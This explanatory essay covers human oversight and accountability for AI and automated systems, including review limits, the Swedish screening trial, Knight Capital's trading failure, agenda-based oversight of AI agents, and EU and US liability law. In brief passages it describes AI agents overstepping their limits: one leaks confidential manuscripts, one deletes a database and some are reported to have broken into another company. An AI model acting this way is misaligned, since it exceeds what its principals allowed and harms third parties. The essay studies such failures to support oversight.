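Human review can become less useful as the machine being checked improves. Suppose a bank's model makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and a loan officer catches 40 of them. The developer then reduces the mistakes to 10, but the officer, who now rarely finds one, catches only 5. Applicants are better off because uncorrected mistakes fall from 10 to 5, but the officer now prevents 5 mistakes instead of 40 for the same amount of work. The bank will therefore gain little from adding more of the same review.

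Software can also influence the result before the reviewer sees anything. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an essay by a technology executive, gives the example of a recruiter who approves a shortlist compiled by AI. The recruiter can reject a weak candidate on the list but cannot consider a strong one the AI left out. The essay contains no measurements of this effect. Wilson and colleagues showed how strongly recommendations can sway people who see every candidate. People who see only the AI's choices have even less chance of correcting its mistakes.

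Finally, disagreeing with a machine often takes more effort and carries more personal risk than agreeing with it. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled. In interviews after the European Commission's experiment, professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A loan officer may be able to accept the model's refusal with a click but have to write a justification to overrule it, and if the borrower then defaults, everyone will know whose decision it was. If the officer wrongly refuses the shopkeeper, the bank will probably never find out, because it cannot observe whether someone would have repaid a loan they never received.

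### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Human review can work well when its designers take these problems seriously. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening.

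The percentages come from comparing the cancers found at screening with those doctors diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number diagnosed later.

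| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings with AI and raised no more false alarms. The 12% fall in cancers diagnosed later was not statistically significant, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure.

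In the mammography screening that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the AI could not clear a woman or recall her for further tests by itself. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 to 10, but radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on these marks. Radiologists decided whom to recall and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. They were told to recall women whose examinations scored in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read examinations alone.

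This arrangement probably worked partly because radiologists looked for cancer before they saw which areas the software had flagged. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions influenced even the most experienced radiologists. The Swedish radiologists were not completely independent, however, because they could see the risk score from the start.

The arrangement also directed the second radiologist's attention to the images most likely to show cancer. Earlier studies of the same software found that about 87% to 90% of cancers detected at screening were in the tenth of examinations with the highest scores. If the same was true in the trial, roughly one in 18 of those examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 156 overall.

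The trial shows that radiologists and AI together found more cancers than two radiologists did without AI. It does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions, because no group of women had the AI decide alone. Sixteen radiologists at one centre read all the images, which came from one manufacturer's machines, so another hospital might get different results.

### The moral crumple zone

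When a system with a human reviewer fails, the reviewer often gets the blame. Yeung used the term "moral crumple zone" when warning about people who approve what software proposes. The term comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compared the person nearest a failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, however, the person protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

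The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why it can be hard to decide how much blame a human overseer deserves. A self-driving Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds earlier but had not recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

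The driver was at fault, because watching the road was the whole job. But Uber had built a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours when almost nothing happened, and research had long shown that people are bad at this. The company could have predicted a lapse of attention and planned for it, so the driver was not solely to blame.

Green makes a similar criticism of government. When officials require a caseworker to approve an algorithm's decisions, they can blame the caseworker for mistakes, even though the officials chose the algorithm and set the workload. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a person who works with a system throughout a task from one who can only stop it or let it continue. They want the law to take such differences into account so that people don't become scapegoats for failures outside their control.

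Experiments suggest that the public judges doctors partly by what an AI told them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted the advice than towards those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care.

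In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a fictional radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing an abnormality. In a case about bleeding in the brain, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and about 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes could make them more lenient towards the radiologist, presumably because they realised that radiologists often have good reason to disregard its warnings.

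Participants in these experiments read short stories and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They still suggest a worrying incentive. A radiologist will never be sued for rightly ignoring a hundred false alarms, but may look reckless for ignoring a single correct one. The safest response for the radiologist is to follow the AI's warnings more often, even when the evidence in the image is against them, so the threat of blame can increase the deference that review is supposed to prevent.

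### When review improves decisions

Human review is most likely to help when the reviewer can find information the model lacks. A loan officer who speaks to a shopkeeper may learn that roadworks outside the shop caused a bad month, while an officer who sees only the model's score has no basis for questioning it. Officers are also more likely to notice a disagreement with the model if they form a view before seeing its recommendation, but this helps only if the bank gives them time to investigate and doesn't penalise them for reasonable overrides.

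The bank can test this by adding 100 refusals to the officers' normal work, 50 that it knows are wrong and 50 that it knows are correct. If the officers reverse 35 of the wrong refusals and only one of the correct ones, their review is valuable. If they reverse two of each, it is hardly better than chance, and the bank should change the officers' working conditions or stop relying on them as a safeguard. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, which also gives screeners something to find.

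Testing reviewers on individual files will not reveal every problem. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend also monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, because reviewers can introduce bias even when the AI is fair. For the bank, this means comparing final refusals across groups of applicants and having someone investigate the differences. If the bank does none of this and gives officers ten seconds per file, it is mainly using their signatures to blame them for bad decisions.

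## Answering for decisions too fast or too complex to review

More time would help a loan officer who has ten seconds per file, but it would not help anyone review a trading program that completes a thousand trades a second, because the money has changed hands before a person can read the first trade. It would also do little for an agency that makes a million decisions a day, or for someone facing a mathematical argument too long for any specialist to follow.

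Speed, volume and difficulty prevent review in different ways, so they need different remedies. A fast system can do harm before anyone can react. When there are too many decisions, a person could review any one of them, but no staff could review them all. Some decisions are so difficult that even a competent person with plenty of time cannot tell whether they are right.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, list "execution velocity" (AI systems acting faster than people can step in) as one reason nobody ends up answering for what AI agents do. They also warn against explaining a failure by saying that the system was autonomous. If an agent deletes a company's live database, somebody gave it permission to delete things and somebody connected it to the database. People had time to review those earlier decisions, so they can answer for them even if nobody could have stopped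 the deletion.

### Why checking a sample is not enough

AI systems now produce far more work than people can read. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, reports that by June AI agents accounted for 64% of the output that OpenAI's business customers got from ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. If an engineer using such agents contributed 45 times as much code each day as before, a colleague who once needed 20 minutes to read a day's work would need 15 hours at the same pace.

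The usual response to high volume is to check a sample. Suppose the welfare agency's software makes a million decisions a day, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers check 1,000 at random. On average their sample contains

1,000 × 100/1,000,000 = 0.1 wrong decisions.

The reviewers will find one error every ten days, assuming they recognise it. In that time the software makes 1,000 wrong decisions. At five minutes per file, the checking takes more than 80 hours a day, which is full-time work for about ten people.

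A random sample is also slow to reveal that a system is getting worse. If the number of errors doubles to 200 a day, a month of checking will typically find six errors instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sampling works much better for common errors. If a bad update made the software wrong in 5% of cases, the next day's sample would contain about 50 mistakes.

Reviewers can catch more errors by looking where errors are likely, as the Swedish screening trial did when it gave the riskiest mammograms to a second radiologist. Suppose the agency can pick out 10,000 suspicious decisions a day that contain 80 of the 100 errors. Checking 1,000 of those will find about eight errors a day instead of one every ten days. That still leaves about 92 people a day with a wrong decision, so the agency has to prevent most errors before they happen.

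### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues use the term *reactive oversight* for intervening after a system starts to act. They think this is not enough for AI agents, because approving every action defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing the overall pattern may come too late. They would add *anticipatory oversight*, in which the principal sets the agent's rules and limits in advance, then revises them after inspecting what the agent did. Reactive oversight still has a place, since the rules also state when the agent must stop and call a person.

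Managers have long delegated by setting goals beforehand and judging the results afterwards. But new employees also learn from colleagues what the boss cares about, and the boss can ask whether they have understood. A principal can't count on an AI agent to learn this way, so the principal has to write down much more.

Baum and colleagues follow their secretary agent, which handles a research group leader's correspondence, through three phases. It sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges or declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour.

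In the *specification* phase, the leader writes what the paper calls an agenda. For this agent, it might include:

- *Purposes.* Keep joint projects moving and answer routine messages within a day.
- *Limits.* Decline meetings where necessary, but never agree to a contract.
- *Values.* Respect the confidentiality of unpublished work, and treat supervising students as important.
- *Escalation conditions.* Ask the leader before answering a journalist's question, or whenever two of these instructions conflict.

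Much of this comes from the leader's roles. A supervisor owes students time, and a university employee has to follow the university's confidentiality policy. Roles can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to a funder is due. The agenda should deal with the conflicts the leader can foresee. The leader can test a draft agenda on simulated messages before letting the agent handle real ones.

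In the *runtime* phase, the agent works without asking for approval of each item. Written instructions alone will not keep it within the agenda. Its developer can train it to respond to the leader's reasons, build restrictions into its decision-making, and put barriers around it, such as a mail server that refuses to send certain files. Suppose a correspondent asks for an unpublished manuscript, and the agent sends it because the correspondent is a fellow researcher and the manuscript is relevant to their discussion. The agent does the same for several other people, each time for a sensible reason, until confidential work is circulating far more widely than the leader would accept.

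In the *inspection* phase, the leader checks the agent's actions against the agenda. Reading every message would take too long, so the leader needs a summary that groups them, for example by type of correspondent. It might show which manuscripts the agent forwarded and how many students it turned away. Inspection can reveal values the leader holds but never wrote down, and choices the agenda left open. People affected by the agent's work should also have a say. A co-author, for example, might object that the manuscript was not the leader's alone to share. The leader then changes the agenda, perhaps to require every co-author's consent before a manuscript goes out, and the agent starts the next week under the new version.

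Learning by revision works well for the students, who can still get appointments, but revising the agenda can't recall manuscripts that have already been sent out. So the first version of an agenda has to cover irreversible harms, while the leader can discover many of the reversible ones along the way.

When something goes wrong, the phase in which it went wrong helps to show who should answer for it. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

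| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The leader never mentioned that students take priority | The principal |
| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The leader allowed exceptions for co-authors, but the software stored a flat ban | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent does not act as the agenda requires | The agent sends a manuscript despite a clear instruction | The developer |
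| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The leader never opens the weekly summary, or the software produces one that nobody could read | The principal if careless, the developer if the records are unusable |

The table assumes a single principal. Baum and colleagues leave out cases where the principal is an organisation, several people share oversight, or agents negotiate with one another. A bank would first have to decide which manager writes the agenda and which reads the results, or it would face the problem of many hands again.

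### Answering without being at fault

Suppose none of these failures occurs. The agenda was careful, the agent followed it and the leader read every summary, but a confidential draft still reached a stranger through an exchange that nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues think the leader must answer for the leak anyway. They call this strict answerability, an idea that one of them had developed earlier. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person is answerable for a harm if:

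1. that person caused it, and
2. they already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault. Kiener illustrates them with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver caused the death, and anyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people, so the child's parents can demand an answer. The answer may be only that the driver was careful, could not stop in time and is sorry. But a driver who called it bad luck and walked away would treat the parents with contempt.

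Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason to do something remains after someone fails to do it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but could not do so has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who took every precaution and still hit a child has reason to do the next best thing, which includes explaining what happened and acknowledging the parents' loss.

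Gardner's point shows that the driver ought to do something, but the parents' right to demand it is less obvious. A neighbour also has reason to comfort them, and they cannot demand that. They have a stronger case for demanding something of the driver, who put the child at risk, even if the risk was reasonable, and who may be the only person who can tell them what happened. The case is stronger still against a company that uses an AI agent, because the company took the risk for its own benefit and holds the records.

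Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's judgement and denies that the driver is answerable. He argues that to answer for something, a person must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and the driver had none when the child ran into the road. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when it was possible to take precautions. The group leader had that opportunity while writing and revising the agenda.

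Strict answerability is a much lighter burden than strict liability, under which a court can make someone pay or punish them however careful they were. A leader who is strictly answerable owes an explanation but can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care. Strict answerability therefore closes only part of the responsibility gap. If an AI agent wrongly stopped a claimant's benefits, someone would always owe the claimant an explanation, but the claimant might have to rely on the law to get any money.

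Several people can be strictly answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues say that the developer's responsibility does not reduce the leader's, and that each must answer in full. The deployer seems the best one to ask first, because the injured person usually deals with it already and it can get information from the developer more easily than the injured person can.

### Choosing to take responsibility

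Kiener had earlier proposed that people could make themselves answerable for harm simply by saying so. Making a promise creates a new duty. Similarly, an engineer who told an injured patient "I will answer for this" would then owe the patient an explanation. Only people involved in developing or using the system could do this, because an offer from a stranger would be useless and perhaps insulting. But people could not make themselves blameworthy this way, since blame requires fault.

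If taking responsibility is voluntary, the responsibility gap remains whenever no one volunteers, and those with the most to explain have the most reason not to. Kiener suggested requiring people to take responsibility as a condition of certain jobs. Strict answerability goes further because it does not depend on anyone's agreement. But volunteering is still useful when many people are answerable, since it gives the injured person a specific person to question. Kiener (2025) brings the two ideas together in a book.

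Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that when an AI system harms someone, its developers ought to apologise, explain and put things right as far as they can, even if they are not to blame. He compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, although they did not pour it. Goetze explains this by *moral entanglement*, which exists when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another being's behaviour begins. The parents are entangled with the child because they helped to shape the child. Developers are similarly entangled with an AI system because they choose its training data, decide what to reward and judge when its training is complete.

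On Goetze's account, these reasons are stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why a parent owes more for a child's actions than a citizen does for a country's. Oddly, this implies that an engineer who loves the job would owe an injured patient more than a colleague who does it only for the pay. Goetze also appeals to professional duties, which bind both engineers equally and seem a better basis for what they owe. Focusing on individual professionals carries a further risk, because a company could let its engineers apologise while it kept selling the same product.

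### Luck and the appearance of control

Strict answerability makes people answer for bad luck. Suppose two group leaders write the same careful agenda for their agents. One agent gets a strange request that the agenda does not cover and leaks a manuscript, while the other never gets such a request. Only the first leader has a leak to explain. Baum and colleagues accept that luck matters, but they deny that bad luck puts the leader at fault, because the leader may have a good excuse. Their reply is convincing as long as answering means explaining. If the university dismissed everyone who had a leak to explain, it would be punishing bad luck. It could reduce the role of luck by examining both agendas before anything went wrong.

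Critics might also object that agendas, inspection records and revisions create an illusion of control. A bank could hold a monthly meeting about its agent's agenda, file the minutes and never change a word. Baum and colleagues concede this danger and claim only that their framework makes the pretence easier to identify. But somebody still has to look for it, and people inside an organisation may sincerely believe its paperwork reflects real control.

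In March 2012 the chief executive of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, signed an annual certificate about the firm's controls on automated trading. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rules, although the chief executive believed it covered the controls themselves. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. None of the firm's reviews had considered what would happen if the software that sent its orders to market malfunctioned.

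### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading software malfunctioned for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, explains how the malfunction happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of its functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped this code once an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The new code used the same switch that had once turned on the old function. When orders for the new service arrived on 1 August,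 the eighth server ran the old code, which kept trading after customers' orders had been filled because the counter no longer stopped it.

The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the router kept sending orders while they looked for the cause. Their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and was not linked to anything that would stop the orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code as well.

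Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. The SEC noted that the emails were a chance to fix the problem, although Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but Knight had nine years to delete the old code and several days to compare eight servers, and it had to answer for failing to do either.

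The SEC's market access rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it appears to be a mistake or would take the broker past a preset financial limit. With limited exceptions, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these safeguards and cannot leave them to a customer. The chief executive must certify every year that the safeguards comply with the rule, so a named person is answerable for oversight put in place before the trades occur.

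Knight paid $12 million to settle what WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes as the first enforcement action under the rule. It also bore the $460 million trading loss. The risk of such a large loss gave Knight a strong reason to check the eighth server, but it had no procedure requiring anyone to do so. The case therefore counts against the view that organisations will be careful enough if they have to bear the cost of their mistakes.

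### Keeping a human's choice effective

People can set limits in advance on what a fast system may do, but those limits work only if something enforces them at the system's speed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed that limit. In 45 minutes the firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have ended the episode in about a second.

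A hard limit is one that an AI system cannot exceed, whatever it decides. For example, a bank's payment system could reject any transfer above 10,000 euros from the bank's AI agent. Telling the agent not to transfer more than that would not be a hard limit, because the agent may misunderstand or disobey. The limit must also cover totals, or the agent could send 9,000 euros a hundred times.

An automatic halt stops a system when it behaves unusually, such as when the welfare agency's agent closes three times as many claims in an hour as it normally does. Designers have to decide what should happen after the halt. A broker can usually stop sending orders safely, but if stopping the agent also stopped the agency's payments, the halt would hurt the claimants it was meant to protect. Claims should stay open and payments should continue until a caseworker has found the cause.

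Delay suits decisions that are irreversible but not urgent. It leaves time to learn more before acting, and it lets the people affected do some of the reviewing. Suppose the agency's 100 daily errors are all wrongly closed claims. It could write to claimants before closing a claim and keep paying them for another ten days. If 60 of the 100 object in time, the agency can correct 60 errors a day, whereas its random sample would find one every ten days. Claimants can often notice these mistakes because they know their own circumstances. But some will be too ill to reply or will not understand the letter, so a caseworker should contact those with the most to lose.

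In a staged release, a deployer tries a system on a few cases before using it on all of them. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but the trading service that needed the code did not start until 1 August, so the fault could not appear during the early stages. A stage is informative only if the system does its real work and somebody examines the results before the next stage begins.

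Logs let people reconstruct what a system did and who authorised it. They are essential for accountability afterwards, but they prevent harm only if something draws attention to them in time. Knight's 97 emails failed to do this. Bolling reports that in July 2026 OpenAI took three days to realise that its own agents were responsible for a break-in at another company.

FINRA, which supervises American brokers, now gives similar advice about AI agents. According to Mayer Brown's *FINRA 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), it wants firms considering agents to think about monitoring what the agents can access, recording their actions, restricting what they can do and defining when a human must be involved. Unlike the market access rule, these are points to consider, and they set no standard for how low a limit should be or how quickly a halt should work.

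### When the work is too difficult to check

Limits and halts can contain a system whose work nobody understands, but they do not show whether the work is right. In mathematics, people can establish that a result is right without following every step. Suppose thousands of AI agents work on a problem for a few days and produce a proof that would take one person a hundred years to read.

If a computer has checked the proof, nobody has to spend that century reading it to know that it is correct. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who found the argument or whether anyone trusts them. People still have to read the final statement and the definitions it relies on, and make sure that nobody has added an extra assumption, but this is a much smaller task.

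A checker cannot confirm that a proof establishes what people meant to prove. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A reader who overlooked the force would think the agents had proved that a fluid can do this by itself. That statement required a separate proof, which the mathematician Terence Tao described in November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

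Programmers can prove things about software in the same way. Knight's router was complicated, but one rule for it is simple: never trade more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. With a checked proof that the code obeys this rule, reviewers would not have to search every line for a way to break it. This could be especially valuable where AI writes most of the code. But a proof covers only the program it was written for, and Knight's eighth server was running a different one. Somebody would still have had to check which code was on each server.

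Most decisions about people cannot be handled this way, because nobody can state exactly what would make them right. A bank could prove that its model never uses an applicant's postcode, but not that the model is fair, since other data may reveal where someone lives and people disagree about what fairness requires. The welfare agency could prove that its software never closes a claim without sending a letter, but not that it recognises hardship. For what it cannot prove, the agency needs other evidence, such as test cases with known answers or later results. Without such evidence, it cannot honestly tell a claimant that the software's judgement deserves trust.

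### Deciding not to deploy

People almost always have time to review the decision to deploy a system. A bank that says nobody could have checked ten thousand refusals in time is giving a reason not to delegate them without other safeguards. According to Baum and colleagues, deciding whether to deploy is part of the principal's duty, so a principal who cannot oversee an agent properly should wait. If waiting causes harm, the principal must answer for that too.

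Competition makes waiting harder. Suppose two banks are deciding whether to deploy loan software they cannot yet oversee. The table shows the first bank's yearly profit in millions of euros, and the second bank is in the same position.

| | The rival waits | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| The bank waits | 10 | 4 |
| The bank deploys | 14 | 7 |

A bank that deploys alone wins customers with its quick decisions. If both deploy, neither wins customers from the other and both pay for the software's mistakes. Each bank earns more by deploying, whatever the other does. So both deploy, and each earns 7 million instead of the 10 million it would have earned if both had waited. The table leaves out the shopkeeper, who is harmed by a wrong refusal in either case.

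Companies feel this pressure. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Bolling cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Companies may mean different things by "mature", and some will catch up before they deploy, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many will deploy agents without such a system.

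A rule that applies to every competitor can change the outcome. In the example, a penalty of 5 million for deploying without adequate oversight would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did, because deploying would yield 9 instead of 10 in one case and 2 instead of 4 in the other. The market access rule works similarly, since a broker that pays for proper controls knows that its competitors must too.

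A bank without such a rule can still deploy part of the system by letting the software approve loans by itself and sending every proposed refusal to a loan officer with enough time to consider it. Most customers would then get a quick answer. If the software wrongly approved a loan, the bank would lose its own money and soon find out, but it might never learn that it had wrongly refused the shopkeeper.

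## How the law assigns responsibility

A logistics company buys an AI agent to handle its hiring. The agent reads applications, scores them and sends out rejections by itself. Someone who meets every stated requirement applies to be a warehouse supervisor and is rejected four minutes later. The applicant was ill for two years and suspects that the agent counted the employment gap against them. The company does not know why the agent rejected the application, so it asks the developer. The developer's engineers agree that the application should have gone through but cannot explain the rejection either.

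The applicant may want a reason for the decision, a review of it or compensation. Their legal right to each depends on the country and the date, because some of the most relevant laws do not apply yet.

| Legal device | Who bears the burden | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to provide human oversight (EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Developer and deployer | Applies to hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |
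| Right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Whoever in effect decides | In force since May 2018 |
| Liability without fault for defective software (revised EU Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturer, including the software's developer | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Bar on the defence that the AI acted autonomously (California's AB 316) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
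| Named company in place of the driver (UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024) | The company behind the self-driving system | Passed in May 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

### A duty to provide human oversight

The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

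McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. Article 26 describes the person's qualifications, but it leaves the choice to the employer and does not limit how many applications one person may oversee. Article 14 does not require anyone to look at each rejection. Its requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits.

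A regulator enforcing these duties has to prove that the company neglected them, but not that anyone suffered as a result. The fine can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. None of that money goes to the applicant, who can complain to the regulator but cannot claim compensation under the Act. The applicant also gets no remedy if the company appointed a qualified overseer who missed the mistake, as even experts often do.

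Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The logistics company could reply that the agent scored the application at 41, against a cut-off of 60. That would describe the agent's role accurately, but the applicant still would not know whether the illness affected the score.

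### A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Its preamble cites online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company with 20,000 applications for 50 jobs might argue that it could not hire anyone without automation. But if it relies on contract or consent, it must still let the applicant give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The applicant therefore has a good claim to a second look if they can show that no human really made the decision, even if they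 can't show that it was wrong.

Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an employer cannot escape Article 22 by having a recruiter click "confirm" on every rejection. The recruiter must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made responsibility harder still to evade by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the person asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret and pointed out that the bank made the decisions. Without this ruling, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have owed the person an explanation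 and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In this ruling, the court treated whoever in effect decides as the decision-maker, even if someone else formally makes the decision. If the hiring developer scores applications on its own servers and a recruiter at the logistics company rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the developer may be making the decision in the court's sense, even though it has never rejected anyone. The court did not say how strongly the recruiter must rely on the score for this to apply, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a recruiter who overrules one low score in five.

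In a second ruling, in February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a person refused in this way is entitled to learn which data the company used and how, in terms they can understand, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. The court added that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A developer can often find this out by experiment, even if it cannot interpret its model.

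In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This change would strengthen the logistics company's argument about its 20,000 applications.

### Liability without fault for defective software

Strict liability, unlike negligence, does not require the victim to prove carelessness. The EU has applied it to defective products since 1985, and the revised directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

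The directive will almost certainly not help the job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but its preamble excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination on their own. A lost salary is a purely financial loss, so the directive does not cover the harm that hiring software is most likely to cause, even though it is the law that goes furthest in making developers liable for their software.

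It would do much more for a warehouse worker run over by an AI-controlled forklift. If the worker presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume that the forklift was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the forklift did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, so a manufacturer gains little from being unable to explain how its machine works.

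Even under this rule, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. EU countries may remove this defence, but where it remains, an injury that nobody could have foreseen can go uncompensated, much as in Matthias's argument about learning machines. However, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale if a software update it controlled caused the defect.

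If one company supplied the forklift and another the defective model inside it, each is liable to the worker for the full amount. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. The worker can be compensated before the companies settle how to divide the cost between them.

### A bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316 is narrower. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It makes no exception for small firms or individuals. According to Humanoid Liability, a website about the law on robots, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the victim was partly at fault, or that they took ordinary care.

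The logistics company may still win if it tested the agent properly and monitored it. The statute removes one excuse but creates no new claim, so an applicant in California would have to sue under another law, most likely one against discrimination.

Discrimination claims against the developers of hiring software have become more promising. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through a hiring platform run by the software company Workday and was repeatedly rejected, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated rejecting candidates to it. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated, but the ruling means that a developer whose software does a recruiter's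 work may face the same discrimination claims as the employer.

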